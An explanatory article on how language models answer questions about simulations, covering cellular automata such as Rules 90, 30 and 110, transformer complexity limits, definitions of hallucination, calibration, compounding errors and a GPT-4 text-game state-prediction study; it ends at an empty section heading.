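# How language models answer questions about simulations, and why they can be confidently wrong

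## Questions about simulations and the ways a model can answer them

A simulation works out what a system will do by applying a fixed rule to it over and over. Weather services do this with the atmosphere, and a chess program does it with the positions that could follow a move. People often ask simulation questions of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask what a program will print, where the chess pieces stand after twelve moves, or how big a pattern is after a thousand steps. Sometimes the model works out the result, and sometimes it produces the answer that usually goes with that kind of question. The wording can be identical in both cases, so a reader can't use it to tell which one happened.

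A simulator is a program, or a fully specified set of rules, that produces each state of a system from the one before. The state is all the information about the system at one moment that is needed to produce the next. A photograph of a chessboard does not show the full state of the game, because White's right to castle depends on whether the king has already moved. The transition rule determines the next state from the current state and any action taken, such as a chess move. Forward simulation means working out a later state by applying the transition rule step by step.

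Emergent behaviour is a system-wide pattern that arises from many local interactions and that no single rule describes. A traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards, and no driver follows a rule about jams.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. Each run passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation can go into any one token.

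Without reasoning mode, a model answers almost immediately. If the question is how many cells are live in row 8 of a pattern, the answer can depend only on what the network computes before writing it. In reasoning mode, the model first writes intermediate work, often at length. This work serves as memory, so once row 5 is written, the model can compute row 6 directly from it. That makes forward simulation much easier but doesn't guarantee it, because the model can also fill its intermediate text with general remarks about the system.

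### A worked example: Rule 90

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is about the smallest simulator worth studying. It is a row of cells, each either 1 (live) or 0 (dead), that all update at the same time. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, each identified by a number. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise.

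Row 0 is a single live cell in an endless row of dead ones. The two cells beside it each have exactly one live neighbour, so both become 1. The live cell has no live neighbour and becomes 0, so row 1 is 101. The middle cell now has two live neighbours instead of exactly one, so it stays 0. The two live cells become 0 and the cells just outside them become 1, so row 2 is 10001. Continuing by hand gives the following results, shown alongside the counts for a second rule, Rule 30.

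| Row | Row number in binary | Rule 90 cells | Live cells, Rule 90 | Live cells, Rule 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 10001 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 1010101 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 100 | 100000001 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 101 | 10100000101 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 110 | 1000100010001 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 111 | 101010101010101 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 1000 | 10000000000000001 | 2 | 7 |

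On graph paper, the Rule 90 rows form nested triangles, a figure known as the Sierpiński triangle. The rule itself contains nothing about triangles, so this is a small example of emergent behaviour. The pattern keeps growing: every row is two cells wider than the last, and the triangles get bigger without limit. But the number of live cells can still fall, as it does from 8 in row 7 to 2 in row 8. Someone who knows only the count for row 7 and that the pattern keeps growing will guess 9 or 10 for row 8, or perhaps 16.

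You can get that 2 without computing the rows in between. Over two steps of Rule 90, the contributions that return to the starting cell cancel, so the two steps replace each live cell with one copy two places to the left and another two places to the right. Two copies that land on the same cell also cancel. Four steps do the same at distance four, and eight steps at distance eight. A single live cell therefore leads to two live cells in row 8, one eight places to the left of the start and one eight places to the right.

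Seven is 4 + 2 + 1, so row 7 takes three jumps of different lengths. Each jump doubles the number of live cells and no copies collide, which gives 8. In general:

live cells in row t = 2^(number of 1s in t written in binary)

The number 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which has six 1s, so row 1,000 of the Rule 90 pattern has 2^6 = 64 live cells. Simulating forward to that row means filling in about a million cells. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026), in *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, give the same formula for the number of odd entries in a row of Pascal's triangle. The formula applies to both because the Rule 90 pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd entries live and the even ones dead.

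A shortcut is any way to reach the result without going through every step, and it works only under certain conditions. The counting formula requires a single live cell at the start. If the starting row is 101 instead, the formula gives 8 live cells after seven steps, but there are 2, because 101 is already row 1 and seven more steps lead to row 8. The jumps, however, work from any starting row.

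### Rule 30, where nobody has a comparable shortcut

Rule 30 looks no more complicated. Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, write it as

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue, has an entry for the rows themselves, OEIS's *State of one-dimensional cellular automaton 'sigma' (Rule 30)*, which begins 1, 111, 11001, 1101111, 110010001. It has another for the counts, OEIS's *Number of 1's in n-th generation of 1-D CA using Rule 30*. The counts in rows 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 3, 6, 9 and 12, and anyone would guess 15 for row 9. The count there is 12.

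The entry for the counts has programs but no closed formula. One program computes each count from the previous row, so it still has to produce that row. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz list finding a formula for the counts as an open problem. They do prove one for Rule 22, in which a cell becomes live if exactly one of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) is live. The count in row t of Rule 22 is 2 to the power of the number of 1s in the binary form of t/2 (rounded down), times 3 if t is odd. Rule 22 and Rule 30 differ in only one term when written algebraically, so the look of a rule is a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists.

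Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for settling whether finding the nth cell of Rule 30's middle column takes effort at least proportional to n. Running the rule directly takes effort that grows with n². The question is about one cell rather than the count in a row, but it is the best-known form of the problem, and it was still open in September 2026 when *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) appeared. That paper rules out small versions of one kind of shortcut by showing that a simple machine that reads the binary digits of n from last to first and outputs the nth middle cell would need at least 8,191 internal states.

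For Rule 90, by contrast, Natal and Al-saadi note that the effort to find any single cell grows only with the logarithm of n. Their own method speeds up every one-dimensional automaton, including Rule 30, by building a table that gives the result of several steps at once. The gain is slight because the table quadruples in size with each extra step it covers, so the time to reach row n falls only from n² to n²/log n. They estimate that a table for 27 steps at once would take up 4.5 petabytes and need about 60 years of running to overtake a well-optimised ordinary program.

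None of this proves that Rule 30 has no good shortcut. People, and recently machines, have found shortcuts where none were known. A Russian-language report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built around the language model Gemini. The system examined simulated runs of 11 Turing machines (minimal abstract computers), then found and formally proved rules that each cover many steps at once. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines ever stops, so a shortcut can settle one question about a system without settling others.

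### Three routes to an answer

Suppose someone asks a language model how many cells are live in row 8 of Rule 90. The model can carry out the steps, either in its written reasoning or, up to a point, inside the network. It can use a valid shortcut, such as one based on the number of 1s in the binary form of 8. Or it can recall what people usually say about such systems and answer from that.

Carrying out the steps works for any rule and any starting row, but the amount of computation grows quickly, and one wrong cell can cause errors in every later row. A system that can write and run a program can have the computer do the steps. A valid shortcut takes little computation even for row 1,000,000, provided that its conditions hold. Recall takes almost none, and it can be correct. The Rule 90 counts 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4, 8, 2 form a well-known sequence, and if the sequence was in a model's training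 text, the model can repeat the ninth number correctly without applying any rule. If the model has learned only that Rule 90 grows into a triangle, recall gives a number that is too large.

A correct answer alone does not show how a model reached it. For row 7 of Rule 90, forward simulation and the binary formula both give 8 live cells, but so does the mistaken idea that row t always has t + 1 live cells. Rule 22's formula does not apply to Rule 30, yet it gives the correct Rule 30 count in rows 1, 3 and 7. The next row in this series is 15, where the formula gives 24 and the true count is 22. A model might also recall only that Rule 30 looks random and guess that about half of the cells are live. Row 64 is 129 cells wide, so this guess gives 64 or 65, and the count in OEIS is 64. For row 65 it gives 65 or 66, but the count is 56.

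Questions on which the routes give different answers are therefore far more useful for telling the routes apart than questions on which they agree. Row 8 distinguishes forward simulation from the t + 1 idea, which repeated questioning on row 7 can't do.

### What "lacking an internal model" can mean

A common explanation for wrong answers is that the language model has no internal model of the system. An internal model is whatever inside a language model tracks the state and the transition rule well enough to give right answers in new cases. This definition depends only on what the internal model does, so the network doesn't need to contain a picture of the row.

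A model may have the wrong rule for a simulation but apply it flawlessly. If it treats Rule 90 as "a cell becomes 1 if at least one neighbour is 1" and starts from a single 1, it can count 8 ones in row 7, which happens to be right, and 9 in row 8, which is wrong.

The model may apply the right rule but get the state wrong. For example, if it leaves out the live cell at the right-hand end when copying row 6, row 7 will have 6 live cells instead of 8. Row 8 will have 2, which is the correct number, but one of them will be in the wrong place. We would therefore find the error by asking where the live cells in row 8 are, but not by asking how many there are.

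Or the model may track no state at all and rely only on an association between automata of this kind and growth. If its answer is wrong, the error doesn't come from a faulty step, because the model didn't simulate any steps.

The difference affects what to try next. Putting the rule in the question should help a model that has the wrong one, and writing out each row should help a model that loses cells. Either change may not do much for a model that tracks nothing. A model can also use a valid shortcut to answer correctly without tracking rows. If the pattern starts from a single live cell, counting binary digits gives the right count for every row, but the model couldn't tell from the count alone which cells are live.

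### Hallucination and the reference world

People usually call a confident falsehood from a language model a "hallucination", but researchers use the word in incompatible ways. The position paper *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual questions might not, because it is true.

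They propose making three choices explicit before using the word "hallucination". The reference world is the set of states, histories and rules used to judge claims. The view function specifies which part of that world the model is given. The conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Once these are set, every claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

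For the row 8 question, the reference world is the set of possible rows together with the Rule 90 transition rule and a single live cell at the start. The view is what the question contains, such as the rule and row 0 but not the later rows. The conflict policy matters when the question misstates the rule. If the question defines Rule 90 with "at least one neighbour" instead of the standard "exactly one", the true answer is 9 under a policy that prioritises the question's definition and 2 under a policy that prioritises the standard one. A test that doesn't specify the policy can mark either answer wrong.

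Simulated worlds suit this definition unusually well because a program can compute whether each claim is true. Liu and colleagues work through chess as an example, and their companion benchmark, HalluWorld, applies the idea to gridworlds, chess and computer terminals.

One objection to the formal definition is that it counts arithmetic mistakes as hallucinations. Suppose a model states the formula for Rule 90 correctly and writes that 7 has three 1s in binary, but then calculates 2^3 as 6. Its answer, "Row 7 has 6 live cells", is false in the reference world and so meets the definition, but most people would call it a slip in arithmetic.

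Liu and colleagues also want to avoid that consequence. They write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination", and they intend the word only for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, not from bad planning or training that pushes a model to sound sure. But their formal test uses only the claims in the output. Nobody can tell from the sentence "row 7 has 6 live cells" whether the model had a wrong picture of the row or made a careless mistake in writing the last line, so the test can't draw the distinction they intend.

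Under a narrower definition, a model hallucinates when it is uncertain but gives a confident answer. On this view, it does so partly because the usual grading gives no credit for "I don't know". An arithmetic slip in an otherwise sound derivation need not count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues trace this view to 2025 work by Kalai and others, and discuss it as a rival to their own. They reply that confidence is only part of the problem. If a web-browsing agent's internal picture of a page leaves out the Submit button, the agent might detect and report its uncertainty, and so assert nothing false, but it still couldn't submit the form.

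Both usages have merit, and the choice between them is largely practical. The broad sense is the better default for questions about simulations because anyone can check a claim by running the rule, while the narrow sense also requires measuring how sure the model was. Figures from studies that use the narrow sense aren't directly comparable with counts of false claims.

### Calibration and abstention

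Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers and about eighty of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The confidence can be a percentage that the model writes or a probability taken from its computation of the next token. Tone isn't a measure of confidence, because a model can write "Row 8 has 9 live cells" in the same fluent, flat way whatever the probabilities behind it. A vague hedge doesn't help much either. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", and their test excludes it unless the model gives a figure, such as 70%.

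A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that gets half of a set of questions right and reports 50% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

Abstention means saying that the answer cannot be determined. With simulations, this covers two situations that are easy to confuse. If the question leaves out the starting row, the number of live cells in row 8 is undetermined. But when the question specifies Rule 30, a single live starting cell and row 1,000, the count is a definite number that can be found with about a million cell updates. A model that can't do those updates can correctly say that it can't work out the count, but not that the count is unknowable.

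## What theory says about computing many steps at once

A model that answers immediately performs the same number of sequential operations whether the question is about row 8 of a cellular automaton or row 800,000. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, every token position gathers information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then transforms it. A layer processes all positions at the same time, but it depends on the results of the layer below. The longest chain of dependent operations therefore runs from the bottom of the stack to the top, and engineers fix its length when they design the model. A longer question adds positions to process in parallel, but not layers.

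### The class TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem about circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1, for some fixed k. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates whose depth stays the same however long the input gets, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.

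TC0 circuits can do many computations. A single threshold gate can check whether a written-out row has at least eight live cells. TC0 circuits can even compute the state of a Rule 90 cell many steps later, because the cell is live exactly when an odd number of particular starting cells are live, and threshold gates are good at counting.

The proof assumes that every number inside the transformer has about log n bits, which is enough to store a position in the text but far too little to store the text itself. A small, shallow circuit can do arithmetic on such short numbers, and threshold gates can compute the averages that attention needs. Stacking a fixed number of layers then gives a circuit of fixed depth. So if a transformer answers some kind of yes/no question correctly at every input length without writing anything first, that kind of question is in TC0. This holds for any weights, so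 more training can't remove the limit.

The TC0 limit is close to exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the vectors that represent each token may grow with the input. If the numbers inside the model instead have a fixed size, like the 16-bit numbers in real systems, the limit drops to AC0, a weaker class whose circuits have no threshold gates and can't decide whether most bits in a long string are 1.

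Blank tokens also help up to a point. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compute every function in TC0 if it gets enough blank tokens to process before it answers. These tokens allow more parallel work but add no sequential steps, because they are all present from the start.

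### Following five cups

The standard hard case for such a model is to work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of n swaps. The state is one of 120 possible arrangements of the cups, and the transition rule applies the next swap. The obvious method takes n steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

If TC0 circuits could solve this problem for lists of any length, TC0 would equal a class called NC1, whose circuits use gates with two inputs and may get deeper in proportion to log n. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The difficulty doesn't arise with four cups, because any shuffling of up to four objects breaks down into simple counters that a shallow circuit can handle, but this decomposition fails with five objects.

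The claim that a transformer can't follow five cups at once through arbitrarily long lists is therefore conditional. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that no one knows whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If it did, most of the limits in this area would disappear. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the five-cup problem is provably outside AC0, so the limit is unconditional for numbers of fixed size.

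### How many steps a model has to write

A model can get past this limit by writing intermediate steps, because it runs through all its layers again for each new token and can use the results it has already written. In the cups example, it can write the arrangement after each swap, and each arrangement depends only on the previous one and the swap just made. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can.

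*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power a transformer gains from writing different numbers of intermediate steps. Its bound for log n steps is slightly looser than the one in the table, which comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute | Five cups through n swaps? |
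| --- | --- | --- |
| None | At most TC0 | No, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| Proportional to log n | Still at most TC0 | No, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite automaton can do, and at most what a computer can do in roughly n² time | Yes |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Yes |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads its input. The five cups are a finite automaton with 120 states.

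In the constructions behind the two lower rows, the transformer uses the text as memory. To imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape, it records each move of the machine's head. It adds up the moves to find the head's current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol written then. Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention and slightly modified layers for this. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result by Jiang and others that ordinary attention is also enough to imitate any Turing machine if the written work has no length limit.

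The amount of writing depends on the system. Tracking n swaps requires writing n short arrangements, one after each swap. Writing out rows 0 to t of Rule 90 or Rule 30 from a single live cell requires (t + 1)² cells, which is 81 cells through row 8.

The theorems express all this relative to the length of the input, which can mislead when the question is about a simulation. "Row 1,000,000" is only a few characters long, so a number of written steps that is modest relative to the question's length is far too small to fill in the rows. Complexity theorists usually avoid this problem by writing the number of steps in unary, as a string of t marks, so that a question about more steps is also longer, but people don't do that when they type questions into a chatbot. Even with the number written in unary, Merrill and Sabharwal expect that polynomially many passes through a large model would usually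 be impractical.

Li and colleagues also tested the theory on small transformers that they trained from scratch on four tasks: modular addition, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Theorists believe that the last three need sequential work. On those three, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers. For the simplest kind of modular addition, deciding whether a sum is odd or even, one layer was enough without intermediate steps.

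A model can also add sequential steps without writing them out. A looped transformer passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it could do a long computation before giving a short answer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that written steps allow in the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds is only log n. But repetition alone doesn't guarantee a long computation. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it over many rounds. It proves that a diffusion model stays within TC0, even with infinitely many rounds, if the network it uses in each round is in TC0.

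### Shortcuts that shallow networks can learn

Even under the TC0 limit, a network with sixteen layers can often follow far more than sixteen steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The network can combine actions before working out any state. Given a list of 100 swaps, it can merge swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time. That leaves 50 rearrangements, and pairing them again leaves 25. After seven rounds, a single rearrangement has the same effect as the whole list, and the network applies it to the starting row of cups. A million swaps would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the list, but still without limit, so no fixed number of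 layers covers every length, though it can cover very long lists.

Many automata have shortcuts with a fixed number of layers. Telling whether a list has an odd or even number of 1s takes one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s and the rest of the layer checks whether the total is odd. Liu, Ash and colleagues found a two-layer shortcut for tracking a walker who steps left or right in a corridor and stays put when a wall is in the way. It works for any number of moves. A fixed number of layers is enough for every automaton that breaks down into counters and resettable memory cells. The automaton for tracking five cups as they are swapped doesn't break down that way, so its shortcut needs more layers as the list of swaps gets longer, unless TC0 = NC1.

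None of this carries over directly to a cellular automaton. The pairing method must track where each combined action sends every possible state, and a row of 20 cells has 2^20 states, or over a million. Rule 90 has a good shortcut because of its special structure. For a rule with no known structure of that kind, the only shortcut from the theorem needs an impractically wide network.

Liu, Ash and colleagues then tested whether transformers learn such shortcuts through training. They trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. Each model was trained on at most a million random sequences of 100 actions and had to output the state after every action. With two possible actions there are 2^100 such sequences, so memorising them could not have worked. For every automaton, including the five cups, the best model from 20 training runs got over 99% of states right on new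 sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, however, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising. The models also had more trouble when the training data showed only some of the states. This is probably closer to ordinary text, which rarely gives the state of a system after every step.

The learned shortcuts failed on unfamiliar inputs, and odd-or-even counting illustrates why. In a random string of 100 bits, the number of 1s is nearly always between 35 and 65. A network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd will train on many strings with counts like 48 and 53 but almost none with a count of 80. Given a string with 80 ones, it may count correctly and still give the wrong answer. In the experiments, accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from the proportion in training. It also fell sharply on longer sequences.

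A step-by-step method doesn't have this weakness, because it never counts the 1s. It keeps one bit and flips it each time it reads a 1. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state as they read each item, stayed at 100% accuracy in these tests. So did transformers that Liu, Ash and colleagues trained to write out each state and to give more weight to recent text. High accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle unusual ones, even when its answers aren't memorised.

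### When simulation may be the only way

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a large-scale pattern as weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the starting conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. Requiring simulation makes this definition much stricter than the everyday sense of emergence. For example, the number of live cells in a row of Rule 90 isn't weakly emergent, because the binary formula gives it without simulation.

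Wolfram's related idea is computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method finds its outcome with much less work than running it. Both ideas mean that no shortcut exists, which is very hard to prove because the proof must also rule out shortcuts nobody has found yet.

In complexity theory, NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of log n, where n is the input size. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P can be translated into it by a fast parallel method. A fast parallel solution to one P-complete problem would give fast parallel solutions to all of P. Almost nobody in the field expects such a solution to exist, but nobody has proved that it can't.

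According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, computing one cell of a one-dimensional automaton step by step takes about t² operations for t steps on an ordinary computer. Parallel hardware takes about t stages, because it can update all the cells in a row at once. A parallel method that needs far fewer than t stages may still be possible.

For Rule 110, such a method would allow fast parallel computation to solve every problem in P. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both of its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). In earlier work, Cook showed that the rule can imitate any Turing machine. His construction encodes the machine and its tape in the whole starting row, which has a central pattern with one pattern repeating forever to its left and another to its right. It seemed to need exponentially more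 steps than the machine itself, which made it useless for a P-completeness proof. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, reduced the slowdown to a polynomial. Any problem in P can therefore be turned into a question about a cell of Rule 110, and *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) describes Rule 110 as the simplest cellular automaton with a proof of this kind.

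Predicting the Game of Life is P-complete for a similar reason. The game is a two-dimensional automaton in which a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell survives if it has two or three. Small moving patterns called gliders can carry signals, and collisions between streams of them can act as logic gates. A starting pattern can therefore contain any Boolean circuit, and predicting the cell that holds the circuit's output means evaluating the circuit, which is a standard P-complete problem. More generally, according to Wolfram Science, the online edition of Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, predicting any standard universal cellular automaton is P-complete. Prediction can also be P-complete without universality. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* shows this by building circuits into automata in which each cell takes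 the majority state in its neighbourhood.

A system can be hard to predict even if it always settles down. In a "freezing" automaton, a cell that has changed can never change back, so all activity stops after a number of steps proportional to the size of the pattern. Prediction is easy to parallelise for every one-dimensional freezing rule. But *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) builds a two-dimensional automaton from one of these rules, a kind of majority vote, and proves that predicting this automaton is P-complete.

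TC0 lies inside a class called L, the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n. The usual translations between problems in P-completeness proofs need no more memory than that. So if a transformer could predict Rule 110 at once, for every starting row and every number of steps, then P would equal L. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so this limit is conditional too. The table method described earlier speeds up every one-dimensional automaton a little, which contradicts a literal reading of Liu, Preechakul and colleagues' claim that computing a distant cell of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in turn, without shortcuts. Elsewhere they present the inherently sequential nature of cellular automata as a hypothesis that rests on the unproved assumption that some problems in P resist fast parallel solution.

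The evidence for Rule 30 is even weaker. Wolfram Science states a strong suspicion that irreducibility keeps both Rule 30 and Rule 110 out of NC, but notes that there is no known way to establish this for certain.

Even when single cells are hard to predict, other questions about the same system can be easy. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* groups neighbouring cells of Rule 110 into blocks and looks for simpler rules that the blocks obey. Rule 110 cannot produce some sequences of cells, so they can appear only in the starting row. Another sequence can appear in the first 12 steps but never afterwards. Anyone who knows this can correctly say, without simulating anything, that the sequence is absent at step 1,000,000.

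### How small errors add up

Writing enough steps makes a long simulation possible, but each step can go wrong. Suppose that a model gets every step right with the same probability p, and that a mistake at one step has no influence on the others. The chance of n correct steps in a row is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. To find the length at which a flawless run becomes a coin toss, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

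n ln(p) = ln(0.5), so n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula with any success rate s in place of 0.5. The table applies it to a model that writes out, cell by cell, an automaton that starts from a single live cell. Rows 0 to 13 contain 14² = 196 cells.

| Accuracy per cell | 50% horizon, in cells | Chance of 196 correct cells | Last row reached without error at least half the time |
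| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 69 | 14% | 7 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 82% | 25 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 98% | 82 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, though the gain on a test of single steps is only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests made of short tasks can hide real progress. For an automaton, ten times as many cells give only about three times as many rows, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of rows.

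The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues report that it falls over a long run, partly because mistakes already in the text make new ones more likely. If accuracy falls because of length alone, flawless runs become rarer than p^n. If it falls only because of earlier mistakes, the chance of a flawless run doesn't change, since such a run has no earlier mistakes, but the runs that do go wrong contain more mistakes. An average accuracy measured over all steps, including those after a first mistake, will then be too low a value for p and will make the horizon look too short.

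Steps can also share a cause of success or failure. For example, a model might have the right rule in half of its attempts and make no mistakes in those, but get 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, so the formula gives a 14% chance of getting all 196 steps right. The actual chance is 51%, nearly all of it from the attempts with the right rule.

A model can also extend its horizon by correcting its errors. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects half of those errors before going on, its effective accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and its horizon from 69 steps to 138.

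Finally, p^n is the chance of making no mistake, which may be much lower than the chance of a correct answer. Suppose the walker in the corridor has taken 500 steps and the last ten were all to the left. If the corridor is ten cells long, the walker is at the left wall, and any mistakes about the first 490 steps no longer matter. In Rule 90, however, errors spread, because a single wrong cell produces its own copy of the growing pattern on top of the correct one. Estimating how often a model's final answers are right therefore requires knowing both how often the model makes mistakes and how those mistakes affect later steps in the particular system.

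### From theorems to a particular model

The circuit theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For any fixed length, there are only finitely many possible questions, and a large enough network could store the answers. Merrill and Sabharwal note in their 2022 paper that their result doesn't rule out a transformer easily solving a hard problem when the input is short. The result also doesn't give an input length at which transformers should start to fail.

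The hardness proofs also concern worst cases. The proof that Rule 110 is P-complete depends on starting rows built to encode a computation, so it doesn't cover a row with a single live cell and has little to do with the patterns people are likely to ask about. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues accept that a parallel method could work for most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

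A transformer may not learn in training everything that theorems show it can compute. With the right weights, it can track five cups through 100 swaps, but Liu, Ash and colleagues got such models in only some of their training runs, which used data made for the task. A general language model learns from text in which shuffled cups are rare. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between these formal results and real trained models a central challenge for the field. Nobody can yet calculate from a commercial model's number of layers how many swaps it will follow before it loses track of a cup.

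## Controlled experiments on predicting the next state

How many steps a model can simulate correctly depends largely on how often it gets a single step right. To measure single-step accuracy, researchers give a model the current state and an action, ask for the next state, and compare the answer with the simulator's output. The model always starts from a correct state, so its earlier mistakes can't affect the result.

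### GPT-4 and the text games

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers used 31 small text games that people had written to illustrate scientific or everyday ideas, such as mixing paint or running a bath at the right temperature. They modified each game to record its complete state before and after every action, as a list of objects with their properties and relations. The resulting dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, has 76,369 transitions, and they tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them.

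In one example, a cup stands in a sink and the player turns the sink on. The action directly changes one property, whether the sink is on. The game's own dynamics then fill the cup with water. A stove in the same game does not change.

GPT-4 had to predict the direct effect of the action, the response of the environment, or both at once. It usually also had the game's rules in plain English, written either by a person or by a language model that was given the game's code. The table shows its accuracy on transitions in which something changes. Each entry is the better of two scores, one for writing out the whole new state and one for writing only the differences.

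| What GPT-4 predicted | Rules by a person | Rules by a model | No rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 76.1% | 70.8% |
| Response of the environment | 38.6% | 49.7% | 24.4% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 59.5% | 54.1% |

The environment's response was by far the hardest part to predict, and the written rules helped most there. GPT-4 did better on direct effects and the environment's response together than on the environment's response alone, because many of the combined transitions involve only a direct effect. For example, when the player picks up an apple, nothing else in the game reacts.

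GPT-4 handled most on/off properties well. Its mistakes were mostly on properties that need arithmetic, such as a temperature, or practical knowledge, such as the aperture of a camera. When it predicted both stages at once, it also missed some updates that it got right when it predicted the environment's response separately. So at least some of the errors came from applying the two stages together rather than from ignorance of the rule.

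Wang and colleagues point out that ten steps at 59.9% accuracy each would leave less than a 1% chance of getting all ten right. This calculation again uses the p^n formula, and it also assumes that something changes at every step. GPT-4 was more accurate when nothing changed, with a best score of 73.9% for both stages together. Even at that accuracy, ten steps would all be correct only about 5% of the time.

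The paper also reports that people scored 80% on a sample where GPT-4 scored about 50%. This is weak evidence of how far people were ahead in general. Wang and colleagues took the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst, then chose cases so that it would get about half of them right. The four people were co-authors of the paper. The text says they predicted only the direct effects of actions, while the caption of the results says they predicted the complete transition. The paper also gives GPT-4's average as 49%, but the simple mean of its five game scores is 39%. The comparison does suggest that a careful reader can work out the answers to most of the questions, except perhaps in a game about clean energy, where the people scored only 50%.

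### Training a model on the same transitions

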